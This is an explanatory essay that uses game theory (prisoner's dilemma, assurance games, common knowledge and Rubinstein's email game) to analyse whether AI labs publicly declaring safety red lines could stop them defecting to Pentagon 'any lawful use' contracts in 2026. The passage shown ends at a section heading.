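# Making rival AI labs' safety red lines common knowledge to prevent defection

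## The Pentagon's demand, the employees' letter and the basic ideas

An artificial intelligence (AI) company's safety red lines are the uses of its models that it says it will refuse, whatever a customer offers or threatens. Labs, the companies that build the most capable models, compete for the same customers, so a lab that turns down a contract may lose it to a rival that allows the use the lab objected to. One way to deal with this problem is for labs or their employees to declare red lines publicly. If every lab can see that its rivals will also refuse, each has less reason to fear refusing alone.

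Employees of Google and OpenAI tried this in February 2026. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon) was pressing four American labs to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had refused. Google and OpenAI were still negotiating, and some of their employees signed an open letter asking both companies to hold the same red lines as Anthropic.

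### From the 2025 contracts to Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already worked for the military. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced a contract with each of them worth up to $200 million. It wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks largely by itself, for combat, intelligence and office work.

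By February 2026, Claude was the only model running on the military's classified networks, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir. The other three labs served unclassified systems, and for that work they had agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). This was a small concession. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) said that staff on unclassified networks mostly want help with things like slides. The terms matter more when a model moves to the classified networks, where intelligence and weapons work takes place.

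On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, decided what those terms should be. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), he gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An any-lawful-use clause (also called "all lawful purposes") makes the law the only limit on what the military does with a model, so a lab that accepts it can't keep a red line against any legal use.

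The department put this demand to all four labs, but in separate talks. A senior official told Axios in mid-February that one of Anthropic's three rivals had accepted and that the other two were showing more flexibility than Anthropic. Four days later a source identified the lab that had accepted as xAI, which did not respond to requests for comment. The official was confident that Google and OpenAI would follow, but other people close to the talks told Axios that this was far less clear. OpenAI said only that classified work needed a new or modified agreement, and Google declined to comment. Google's decision was also hard to predict from its past conduct, because the company had dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier.

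So a Google executive who wanted to know what OpenAI would do had conflicting reports and nothing definite from OpenAI itself. A Pentagon official said OpenAI was about to agree, while anonymous sources said it might not. The official had an obvious interest in making agreement look certain, and one participant acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for the other three negotiations.

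On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday evening to grant the military unfettered access to Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) describes two threats. The first was a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Other companies that work with the Pentagon would then have to certify that they did not use Claude in that work, so Anthropic could lose much more than one $200 million contract. The second threat was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. Officials wanted to use it to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the military's needs without safeguards.

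Besides making threats, Pentagon officials argued that Anthropic's forbidden uses had many grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate individual cases with a supplier or risk having Claude block a task unexpectedly. They cited the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, in which the military used Claude. They claimed that an Anthropic executive later raised concerns about the raid with Palantir. Anthropic denied this.

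Anthropic's refusal would hurt the Pentagon less if other labs could take its place. "We need them and we need them now," a defence official told Axios of Anthropic before the meeting. But xAI had just signed a contract to bring its model into classified systems, and the department was speeding up its talks with OpenAI and Google. One source saw Google's Gemini as a possible replacement for Claude if Google accepted the terms that Anthropic had rejected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Anthropic as the last of its peers not to supply a new internal military network, which must have made the company look more isolated.

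Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he named two uses that Anthropic's contracts had never included and argued that they should not be added now.

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work but called mass surveillance at home incompatible with democratic values. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model can assemble such scattered records into a picture of any person's life.
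- **Fully autonomous weapons.** These are weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence. His objection was that current models are not reliable enough and that proper guardrails do not exist. He had offered joint research to improve reliability, and the department had not taken up the offer.

The red line on autonomous weapons might not last as long as the one on surveillance, because better technology might answer the objection to autonomous weapons but would only strengthen the objection to surveillance. Anthropic also could not simply accept "any lawful use" and rely on the courts, since some of the surveillance it objected to was legal.

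Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. He wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He also promised that if the department dropped Anthropic, the company would help it switch smoothly to another provider. Anthropic was thus prepared to become a lone refuser, meaning a lab that keeps refusing while at least one capable rival signs.

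### The letter "We Will Not Be Divided"

The open letter was already gathering signatures that Thursday. Its organisers described themselves as unaffiliated with any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that each signer was a current employee of Google or OpenAI, then let the signer choose whether to be named. About half chose to be, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Readers have to rely on the organisers' verification for the anonymous signatures.

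The signers asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to continue refusing permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight. These two uses closely match Anthropic's red lines. The word "continue" implies that both companies were already refusing, at a time when a Pentagon official was telling reporters that both would soon agree.

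More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. That letter put pressure only on Google, while the open letter also let managers at each lab read what the other lab's employees wanted.

The number of signers rose quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports more than 160 at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI by 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February. *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic's Pentagon stand in open letter* reports over 300 and over 60 the next day, shortly before Anthropic's deadline. A blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), gives 573 and 93 on 28 February. By 10 March, after OpenAI had made its own deal with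 the Pentagon, the total had reached nearly 900, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports almost a thousand.

The signers were a small share of each company's staff. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026), so its 93 signers were about 2% of staff. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people, so Google's 573 signers were about 0.3%. Google supplied most of the signatures, but the share of staff who signed was roughly seven times as high at OpenAI. The Google percentage probably understates support among the people who build its models, because Alphabet's total includes many employees who don't work on AI. Nobody could predict from these figures what the leaders of either company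 would do.

### The letter's claim as a game

The signers accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. The letter's central argument was that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand." The signers wanted the letter to create "shared understanding and solidarity", as TechRadar quotes it.

This claim treats the labs as players in a game, which in economics and mathematics means a situation where each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Each lab can sign the contract or refuse it. A lab defects if it signs a contract that crosses a red line its rivals are still holding. The letter's signers claim that a lab defects only because it expects its rivals to sign. By their reasoning, if it knew that its rivals would refuse, it would refuse too, and the Pentagon could no longer play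 one lab off against another.

The signers assumed, without defending the assumption, that a lab will refuse if it is certain its rivals will. Such a lab might instead see a chance to win the whole contract. Whether it refuses or is tempted to sign depends on which of two games the labs are playing.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each lab does better by signing, whatever the others do, but they would all rather that everyone refused than that everyone signed. Two bakeries on the same street face this problem when they decide whether to open on Sundays. Suppose people buy the same amount of bread each week however many days the shops are open. A bakery that opens alone on Sunday takes customers from the other, so each opens, either to gain customers or to avoid losing them. Their sales end up the same as before, but both now pay Sunday wages. A promise from one baker to stay closed would not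 help, because it would make opening more profitable for the other.

In an **assurance game**, also called a stag hunt, each lab prefers to refuse if the others refuse and to sign if they sign. Two friends invited to a costume party may be in the same position. Both would most enjoy going in costume together, but neither wants to be the only one in costume. If each suspects the other will wear ordinary clothes, both will. A phone call can solve this problem, because neither friend gains by wearing ordinary clothes when the other comes in costume.

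An **equilibrium** is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because no driver does better by moving to the left alone. Everyone driving on the left is one too. The bakeries have a single equilibrium, in which both open. The friends have two, one with costumes and one without, and they prefer the first. They can still get stuck in the second, since neither gains by dressing up alone.

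A fact is **common knowledge** when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is stronger than everyone simply knowing the fact. Suppose two friends who usually meet at a café each read at home that it is closed today. Neither can be sure that the other has seen the news, so each may walk there anyway to avoid leaving the other waiting. If they instead read a closure notice together at the café door, each knows that the other knows, and they go somewhere else.

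Labs can have the same difficulty. Google's leaders might learn in confidence that OpenAI plans to refuse, but still worry that OpenAI will sign because it doubts Google will refuse. A public letter helps because the leaders of both companies can read it and expect each other to have read it. But the letter only makes it common knowledge that hundreds of employees want their companies to refuse, so the leaders still have to infer each other's intentions.

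### A two-lab example

The following invented example has two labs, A and B, and one contract offer that crosses a red line both would like to hold. Each pair of numbers shows how good an outcome is for Lab A, then for Lab B, with higher numbers being better. The numbers cover everything each lab cares about, including revenue, staff, principles and any government punishment.

| Choices | No cost for breaking a public line | Breaking a public line costs a lone signer 4 |
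|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A signs, B refuses | 8, 0 | 4, 0 |
| A refuses, B signs | 0, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Both sign | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

In the middle column, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If B refuses, A gets 8 by signing and 6 by refusing. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. A does better by signing in both cases, and so does B, so they both sign and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had refused. The 0 represents what Anthropic risked in February 2026, which was losing the contract to a rival and also being penalized.

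The right-hand column differs only in that both labs have publicly declared their red line, and a lab that breaks it alone loses 4, perhaps because employees resign or customers leave. Its payoff therefore falls from 8 to 4. The example assumes that a lab avoids this loss if its rival signs too, since neither then stands out. A now does better to refuse if B refuses (6 rather than 4), but still does better to sign if B signs (3 rather than 0). This is an assurance game, in which joint refusal and joint signing are both equilibria.

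In the middle column, A signs whatever it hears about B, so the information has no value to it. In the right-hand column, A should refuse if it learns that B will refuse, and sign if it learns that B has signed. The second case was a real possibility in February 2026, when xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The employees who signed the letter assumed that more knowledge would favour refusal. Anyone who drafts such a declaration, or has to judge whether one will hold, needs to know when learning rivals' positions changes what a lab does.

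## Working out which game the labs are in

A declaration that helps a lab keep refusing in one game can tempt it to sign in another, so anyone drafting one should work out the game before choosing the words. This takes four payoffs for each lab, which textbooks call reward (R), when both labs refuse; temptation (T), when it signs alone; punishment (P), when both sign; and the sucker's payoff (S), when it refuses alone. In the two-lab example, before any penalty for breaking a public line, R is 6, T is 8, P is 3 and S is 0.

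### Four payoffs and two comparisons

A lab compares R with T if it expects its rival to refuse, and S with P if it expects its rival to sign. These two comparisons are enough to tell the games apart.

| Game | Order of payoffs | If the rival refuses, the lab | If the rival signs, the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | signs | signs |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | refuses | signs |
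| Chicken | T > R > S > P | signs | refuses |
| Refusing always pays | R > T and S > P | refuses | refuses |

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Labs could end up in this game if customers rewarded a lone refuser but the contract still paid more. Suppose S rises from 0 to 4 in the example while T stays at 8. Lab A now refuses if B signs (4 rather than 3) but signs if B refuses (8 rather than 6). If B publicly promises to refuse and A believes it, A signs, so a declaration would do harm here.

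Rival labs may have different payoffs. Anthropic refused to sign even though xAI had reportedly accepted and an official predicted that Google and OpenAI would follow. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would have signed, and so would a lab in an assurance game if it believed the official. Anthropic's leaders probably either preferred refusing alone to signing with everyone else or still expected Google and OpenAI to refuse.

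A lab can easily overlook one of the four payoffs. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo considers what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it recommends building. It never mentions the possibility that neither would build. A lab that only compares signing a contract with losing it to a rival makes the same mistake, because it leaves out R, the payoff if neither lab signs.

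### How sure a lab has to be of its rival

Let p be the probability, in Lab A's judgement, that B will refuse. If A refuses, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If A signs, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. So A does better to refuse when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used this comparison for companies deciding whether to spend enough on safety. Collecting the terms gives

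p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what A gains by refusing alongside B, multiplied by the chance that B refuses. On the right is what A loses by refusing alone, multiplied by the chance that B signs. The two sides are equal at the critical belief, the lowest probability of B refusing at which A does better to refuse:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The formula works only if R exceeds T. It also assumes that P exceeds S, since otherwise the lab refuses whatever it believes. With T at 8, no belief about B makes refusal the better choice, and the formula would give an impossible probability of 3. When breaking a public line lowers a lone signer's payoff by 4, T falls to 4 and the critical belief is 3 / (2 + 3), or 0.6. A lab that has no idea what its rival will do, and so assigns a probability of 0.5 to its refusing, still signs.

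The critical belief depends heavily on how much a lone signer loses.

| Cost to a lone signer | T | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | None: signing always pays |
| 2 | 6 | 1: even a certain lab only breaks even |
| 3 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.43 |

In Chicken, the inequality is reversed. If S is 4 and T is 8, A refuses only if it estimates that the chance of B refusing is below one in three.

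### Changing beliefs and changing payoffs

A declaration can raise p, a lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold to its red lines, but in a prisoner's dilemma defecting is the better choice whatever p is. Beliefs start to matter only once the payoff for mutual restraint (R) exceeds the payoff for defecting alone (T), which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. One public statement can both raise p and bring T below R if breaking it would lose the lab customers or staff it would have kept had it never made the promise. If nobody will remember the statement or punish the lab for breaking it, T stays at 8.

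Askell and her co-authors list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one term in the inequality: high trust (a higher p), shared upside (a higher R), low exposure (a higher S), low advantage (a lower T) and shared downside (a lower P). In the assurance version of the example, moving any one of the four payoffs one point in the helpful direction lowers the critical belief from 0.6 to 0.5.

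They are not equally effective in the prisoner's dilemma. Raising S reduces the loss from refusing alone, but if B refuses, A still gets 8 by signing and only 6 by refusing. Once S passes P, the labs are in Chicken, where, as Askell and colleagues note, more trust makes cooperation less attractive. So a fund to compensate a lone refuser would help in an assurance game, but it can't create one by itself, because R must also exceed T.

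Jervis gave more weight to S. He thought the fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make other countries less secure. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today chases the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A well-fed hunter can wait and see what the others do. Jervis applied the same idea to white Rhodesians in the 1970s, who were willing to stay if most others stayed but feared being the last to leave. A proposed guarantee of fair payment for their property would have encouraged them to stay by making it less costly to leave late. This fits the assurance version of the example, where raising S from 0 to 1.5 cuts the critical belief to 0.43.

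The game also depends on whether a lab can escape the penalty for breaking its word. The example assumes that it can if its rival signs too. Suppose instead that staff and customers punish a broken promise whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 4, T is still 4, but P falls from 3 to −1. A then does better by refusing, both if B refuses (6 rather than 4) and if B signs (0 rather than −1). Any inescapable penalty above 3 means that A no longer needs to guess what B will do. Labs will be slower to make such a promise, though, because it commits them to accepting 0 if the rival signs.

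Someone who can't tell which game the labs are in should plan for the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and her co-authors point out that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't always true. In practice, this means first requiring labs to give up something of real value to sign, and then working on reassurance.

### Four labs, and suppliers outside the group

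The economist Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, described both games for any number of players while studying how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, defines Sen's isolation paradox as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and Sen's assurance problem as a game in which a player does best to cooperate if every other player cooperates, and to defect otherwise.

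Hammond adds that in a large population one person's choice hardly changes the overall level of cooperation, so defecting tends to remain the better choice unless payoffs jump once everyone cooperates. Such a jump is plausible with a handful of labs, because the military has a supplier until the last capable lab refuses to sign.

Suppose four labs face the payoffs of the assurance example, and the red line fails if any one of them signs. A lab gets 6 if all four refuse, 4 if it alone signs, 3 if it signs along with at least one other, and 0 if it refuses while anyone signs. It should refuse only if it is at least 60% sure that all three rivals will refuse. If the rivals choose independently and each refuses with probability q, then q³ must be at least 0.6, so q must be at least about 0.84. A lab that is 80% sure that each rival will refuse should still sign, because the chance that all three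 refuse is only 51%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Labs that read the same letter and face the same public pressure may well choose alike, and if they always made the same choice, 0.6 for each would be enough. They may also choose differently, if one lab's refusal makes the contract more tempting to another. However their choices are linked, 0.87 for each rival is enough, because the chance that at least one of the three signs can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of signing.

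A signer defeats the line only if it can replace the labs that refuse, so the line had not necessarily failed when xAI accepted in February 2026. A defence official was still saying then that the military needed Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute and would no longer depend on one provider. The two-thirds figure is the department's own count and doesn't show whether the replacements work as well, but it suggests that a lone refuser can be largely replaceable within about four months.

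The military could also get around a refusal by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a lab's consent. If such a model is good enough for surveillance, a joint refusal achieves less, so R falls. In the assurance example, the critical belief rises to 0.75 if R falls from 6 to 5, and if R falls to 4, a lab no longer gains by refusing when the other refuses. A good substitute also gives the military less reason to pay a lone signer well, which lowers T. If R and T fall by the same amount, the critical belief stays at 0.6. The effect therefore depends on whether the lab cares more about preventing the use or about winning the business.

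Some labs may never have shared the red line. Such a lab prefers joint signing to joint refusal (P exceeds R), so no assurance about its rivals will persuade it to refuse. The other labs should assume it will sign and recalculate their own payoffs. If it is a weak supplier, their R may fall only slightly, but if it can do everything the buyer wants, their refusal would protect only their own reputations. xAI may have been such a lab, but its early acceptance doesn't prove it, because a lab that shared the line and expected its rivals to sign would have accepted too.

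### The dispute over whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI competition in general. Most are thinking of the race to build more powerful systems, often with countries as the players. Their models are still useful for analyzing red lines because they show what determines which game the players are in.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, presents a model in which either game can arise. Two countries are racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The winner gets A and the loser gets B, which is smaller. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall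 by c, which represents catastrophic risks such as losing control of the system. If only one country accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

If both keep to the baseline pace, each has an even chance and expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Its gain from accelerating is the difference:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, they are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which has the two equilibria of an assurance game. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.25 for x, accelerating alone brings an extra 2 points before the shared cost, c, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a coordination game if c is 3. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does the same, because it will bear the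 shared cost anyway. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries with good reason to cooperate need ways to verify each other's commitments. They assume that the two countries have identical payoffs and see the risks in the same way, which is doubtful for any two labs.

A later RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In its basic model of the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Adding breakthrough weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that do not follow human intentions.

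Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also classes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, provided that developers' payoffs have the order that defines the game. He proves that such payoffs lead to a single bad equilibrium, but the proof can't establish that real developers have them, which is the point in dispute. He also draws on work by the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why the number of players can matter. If each of many players bears only a small share of the harm it causes, a player gains little by holding back, while the temptation to defect stays the same.

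The essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that real players usually meet again, have reputations to protect and can sign enforceable contracts, so a cooperative equilibrium usually exists. But there may be several such equilibria, and players may prefer different ones, like two friends who want to spend the evening together but favour different pubs. Labs might likewise all want some limit on autonomous weapons but disagree about how much human control to require. A reader who reviewed the essay tested its claim on five textbook examples and found that it fitted four. The exception was advertising, because outside rules restrict what competing companies may say to each other, and rival labs may face the same restrictions.

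Both games may be too simple. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 political science article, argues that neither is usually an adequate model of conflict between states, and that better models of how to enforce agreements would explain more. Askell and her co-authors admit a similar weakness in their own analysis, since companies can cooperate to different degrees and it may be unclear whether a rival has kept to an agreement.

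Judging by the two RAND models, much of the dispute seems to be about the size of the shared harm. A catastrophe would hurt the country that caused it, so a large enough risk gives each side its own reason to slow down. A surveillance contract mostly harms people outside the lab that signs it, and the lab suffers only from its own conscience and any backlash from staff and customers. So even if extinction risk makes the wider AI race an assurance game, labs deciding on a military contract may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

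### Estimating the payoffs from 2026 evidence

The $200 million contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. In February 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current pace of sales extended over a full year, was roughly $14 billion, according to Particle News. The whole contract was worth about 1.4% of that. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At that pace, $200 million is little more than one day's sales.

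These figures give a rough break-even point for T. If commercial and military sales are equally profitable, losing 1.4% of a year's revenue would offset the full benefit of the contract for a lab the size of Anthropic in February. At the third-quarter pace, losing 0.3% would be enough. On this contract alone, R could exceed T even if only a few customers objected. The revenue figures are fairly solid, but the value of signing is much less certain. The Pentagon may spend less than the $200 million ceiling, and that figure leaves out future classified work, which could be worth many times more.

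Percentages of revenue may also make labs look more financially secure than they are. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter and has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it due within twelve months. Its growth also slowed that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Like Jervis's hungry hunter, a company with bills this large may feel unable to pass up revenue or frighten investors.

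S, the payoff from refusing alone, depends partly on how Anthropic's other customers responded. Its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by June, so neither the refusal nor the government's response stopped it growing. This doesn't show how many customers came because of the refusal, since many would have come anyway for better models. But Anthropic's own prospectus warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning is weak evidence that customers left. The net effect on customers could be positive or negative. The government's penalties for refusing are a separate and possibly larger part of S.

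OpenAI's losses from signing are even harder to estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* mentions reports that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for revenue and users. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, responded that the company was seeing a "vertical wall of demand". Neither the reports nor her reply linked these results to the Pentagon deal, and competition from Anthropic's products could explain a shortfall just as well, so the missed targets don't measure what a lab loses by breaking a red line. xAI had also already accepted when OpenAI signed, so OpenAI's experience could not show the full loss to a lab that signed alone.

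The open letter is only a rough guide to how many staff would leave, because signing a letter is much easier than resigning. If one in ten of the 93 signers at OpenAI had left, the company would have lost about nine people, or 0.2% of its staff. That would be trivial for most companies, but a lab may depend heavily on a few researchers, and some people who never signed might leave too. An estimate of how much departures would hurt a lab could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

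The evidence suggests that R and T were close, while S may have been far below P because the government threatened to punish a lab that refused alone. Suppose that, for one lab, refusing alongside its rivals is 1 point better than signing alone, and refusing alone is 9 points worse than signing with the rest. The lab is in an assurance game, but its critical belief is 0.9, so with three independent rivals it would need to be about 97% sure that each would refuse. If its customers objected slightly less to its signing alone, so that signing alone was 1 point better than joint refusal, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would sign even if it were certain that its rivals would refuse.

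## Making each lab's position common knowledge

The chief executives of Google and OpenAI could have called each other in February 2026 and promised to refuse the Pentagon's terms. That might have made each lab more confident that the other would refuse. But staff and customers can't punish a lab for breaking a promise they never heard, so in the two-lab example the labs would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

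Private promises become harder to rely on as the number of labs grows. Suppose Anthropic calls Google, OpenAI and xAI in turn, and each says it will refuse if all the others do. Anthropic now knows that all four are willing. Google knows only about Anthropic and itself, so it may still sign for fear that the other two will. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (Liddell and DeDeo, 2015) simulates groups whose members decide whether to join a risky shared task. Members who follow the "egoist" rule assume that everyone else knows what they know, and they can end up taking part alone. Anthropic would make this mistake if it counted on joint refusal after its three calls.

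Liddell and DeDeo also tested a stricter rule, adapted from the political economist Michael Chwe. Under this rule, a member takes part only with a large enough group whose members are all in contact with each other. Four labs would need six calls to connect every pair, and each lab would also have to know that the calls between the others had taken place, but one public statement could replace all six calls.

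### Two definitions of common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis gave an early account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). A fact is common knowledge in a group, he proposed, if everyone has reason to believe that some state of affairs holds, and that state of affairs indicates to everyone both the fact and that everyone has reason to believe the state of affairs holds. A joint statement on the front page of a newspaper that both chief executives read every morning would qualify. Each has reason to believe that the statement is there, that the other has seen it, and that both labs have adopted the red line. Neither has to think through further levels of belief about each other's beliefs, but either could do so by assuming that the other reasons in the same way.

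The mathematician Robert Aumann gave a more formal definition in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Let E be a fact, such as "both labs have adopted the red line", and let K(E) mean that every lab knows E. Then E is common knowledge if all of these are true:

K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))), and so on without end.

If only K(E) is true, the labs have mutual knowledge. Suppose an investor tells each lab in confidence that both have adopted the line, but doesn't mention telling the other. Both labs then know E, but A can't rule out that B has heard nothing, so K(K(E)) is false.

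Aumann's definition also gives a test that avoids the endless list. The test starts with the actual situation and adds every situation that at least one lab can't rule out. It then adds every situation that a lab couldn't rule out if it were in one of those, and continues until there are no more to add. E is common knowledge only if it is true in all of these situations. In the investor example, they include one in which B has heard nothing, which then adds one in which A never adopted the line.

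### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

If B confirms that it received A's message, and A confirms the confirmation, each reply adds a level of knowledge. But *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even a very large number of confirmations can leave players in a very different position from the one they would be in with common knowledge.

To apply his game to the two labs, suppose that only A knows whether its board has adopted the red line. If the board has not, A signs regardless of what B does. If it has, both labs have the payoffs of the assurance version, with a critical belief of 0.6, and A's computer sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms the message, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability e of being lost. Suppose also that a lone signer loses 4 even though the messages are private,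 so that the example isolates the effect of information.

1. **B has received nothing.** Either A has not adopted the line or its first message went astray. Suppose B initially thought there was a 49% chance that A had adopted it, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and that e is 0.1. The chance is now 0.049 / (0.51 + 0.049), or about 9%, so B signs.
2. **A has sent its first message and received no confirmation.** A's message may have gone astray, with probability e, or it may have arrived and B's confirmation gone astray, with probability (1 − e)e. The probability that A's own message went astray is therefore e / (e + (1 − e)e), which simplifies to 1/(2 − e). This is more than one half however small e is. With e at 0.1 it is about 0.53, so A can be at most 47% sure that B will refuse. It needs to be 60% sure, so it signs.
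3. **B has received A's first message, confirmed it and heard nothing more.** B now knows that A has adopted the line. But by the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that B's confirmation went astray. If it did, A is in the position described in step 2 and signs, so B signs too.

The same reasoning applies to whichever lab sent the last message, so both labs sign no matter how many confirmations have arrived. If only one message in a hundred is lost, an average of 99 arrive before the first loss, and the labs still sign.

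The labs would do better if A sent only one message and neither expected a reply. A would then learn nothing from silence, so it would remain 90% sure that the message had arrived and would refuse. B would refuse if it received the message. A central organiser can achieve something similar. In *Coordination in an Email Game Without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can cooperate as long as few enough messages fail. With the payoffs used here, the labs could tolerate a failure rate of up to 40%.

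| How the labs communicate, if 10% of messages go astray | Less confident lab's belief that the other will refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations without end | At most 0.47 | Both sign |
| One message from A, no reply expected | 0.9 | Both can refuse if it arrives |
| One message to each lab from a mediator | 0.9 | Both can refuse if both arrive |

The unravelling also depends on the payoffs. If a lone signer lost 6, the critical belief would be 43%, so a 47% chance of B refusing would be enough for A to refuse in step 2. Adding more labs doesn't solve the problem. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. Four labs that meet three at a time may therefore have the same problem as two labs exchanging emails.

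### How much certainty is enough

No real announcement is certain to reach everyone, so the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) proposed a weaker standard than common knowledge, called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone else does too, and so on. When p is close to 1, common p-belief supports roughly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge, according to *Beyond unison*, a paper that applies these ideas to people making music together.

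In the two-lab example, the labs need common 0.6-belief, which equals the critical belief. Suppose each lab plans to refuse whenever it is common 0.6-belief that both have adopted the line. When it is, each lab is at least 60% sure that this condition holds, and therefore at least 60% sure that the other will refuse, so neither gains by changing its plan. Rubinstein's labs never reach this level, because the one that sent the last message is always less than 50% sure that it arrived.

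A public declaration can easily create the required level of common belief. If each chief executive who has read the declaration is 95% sure that the other has read it too, the fact that both have read it is common 0.95-belief. Each lab can then have some doubt about its rival's sincerity and still refuse, but not much. If A is 95% sure that B has read the declaration and 60% sure that a B that has read it will refuse, A is only 57% sure that B will refuse, so it signs. A lab that needs to be 90% sure, perhaps because the government would punish it heavily for refusing alone, would refuse only if its doubt about its rival's sincerity were no more than about 5%.

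### When each lab makes its own estimate of the payoffs

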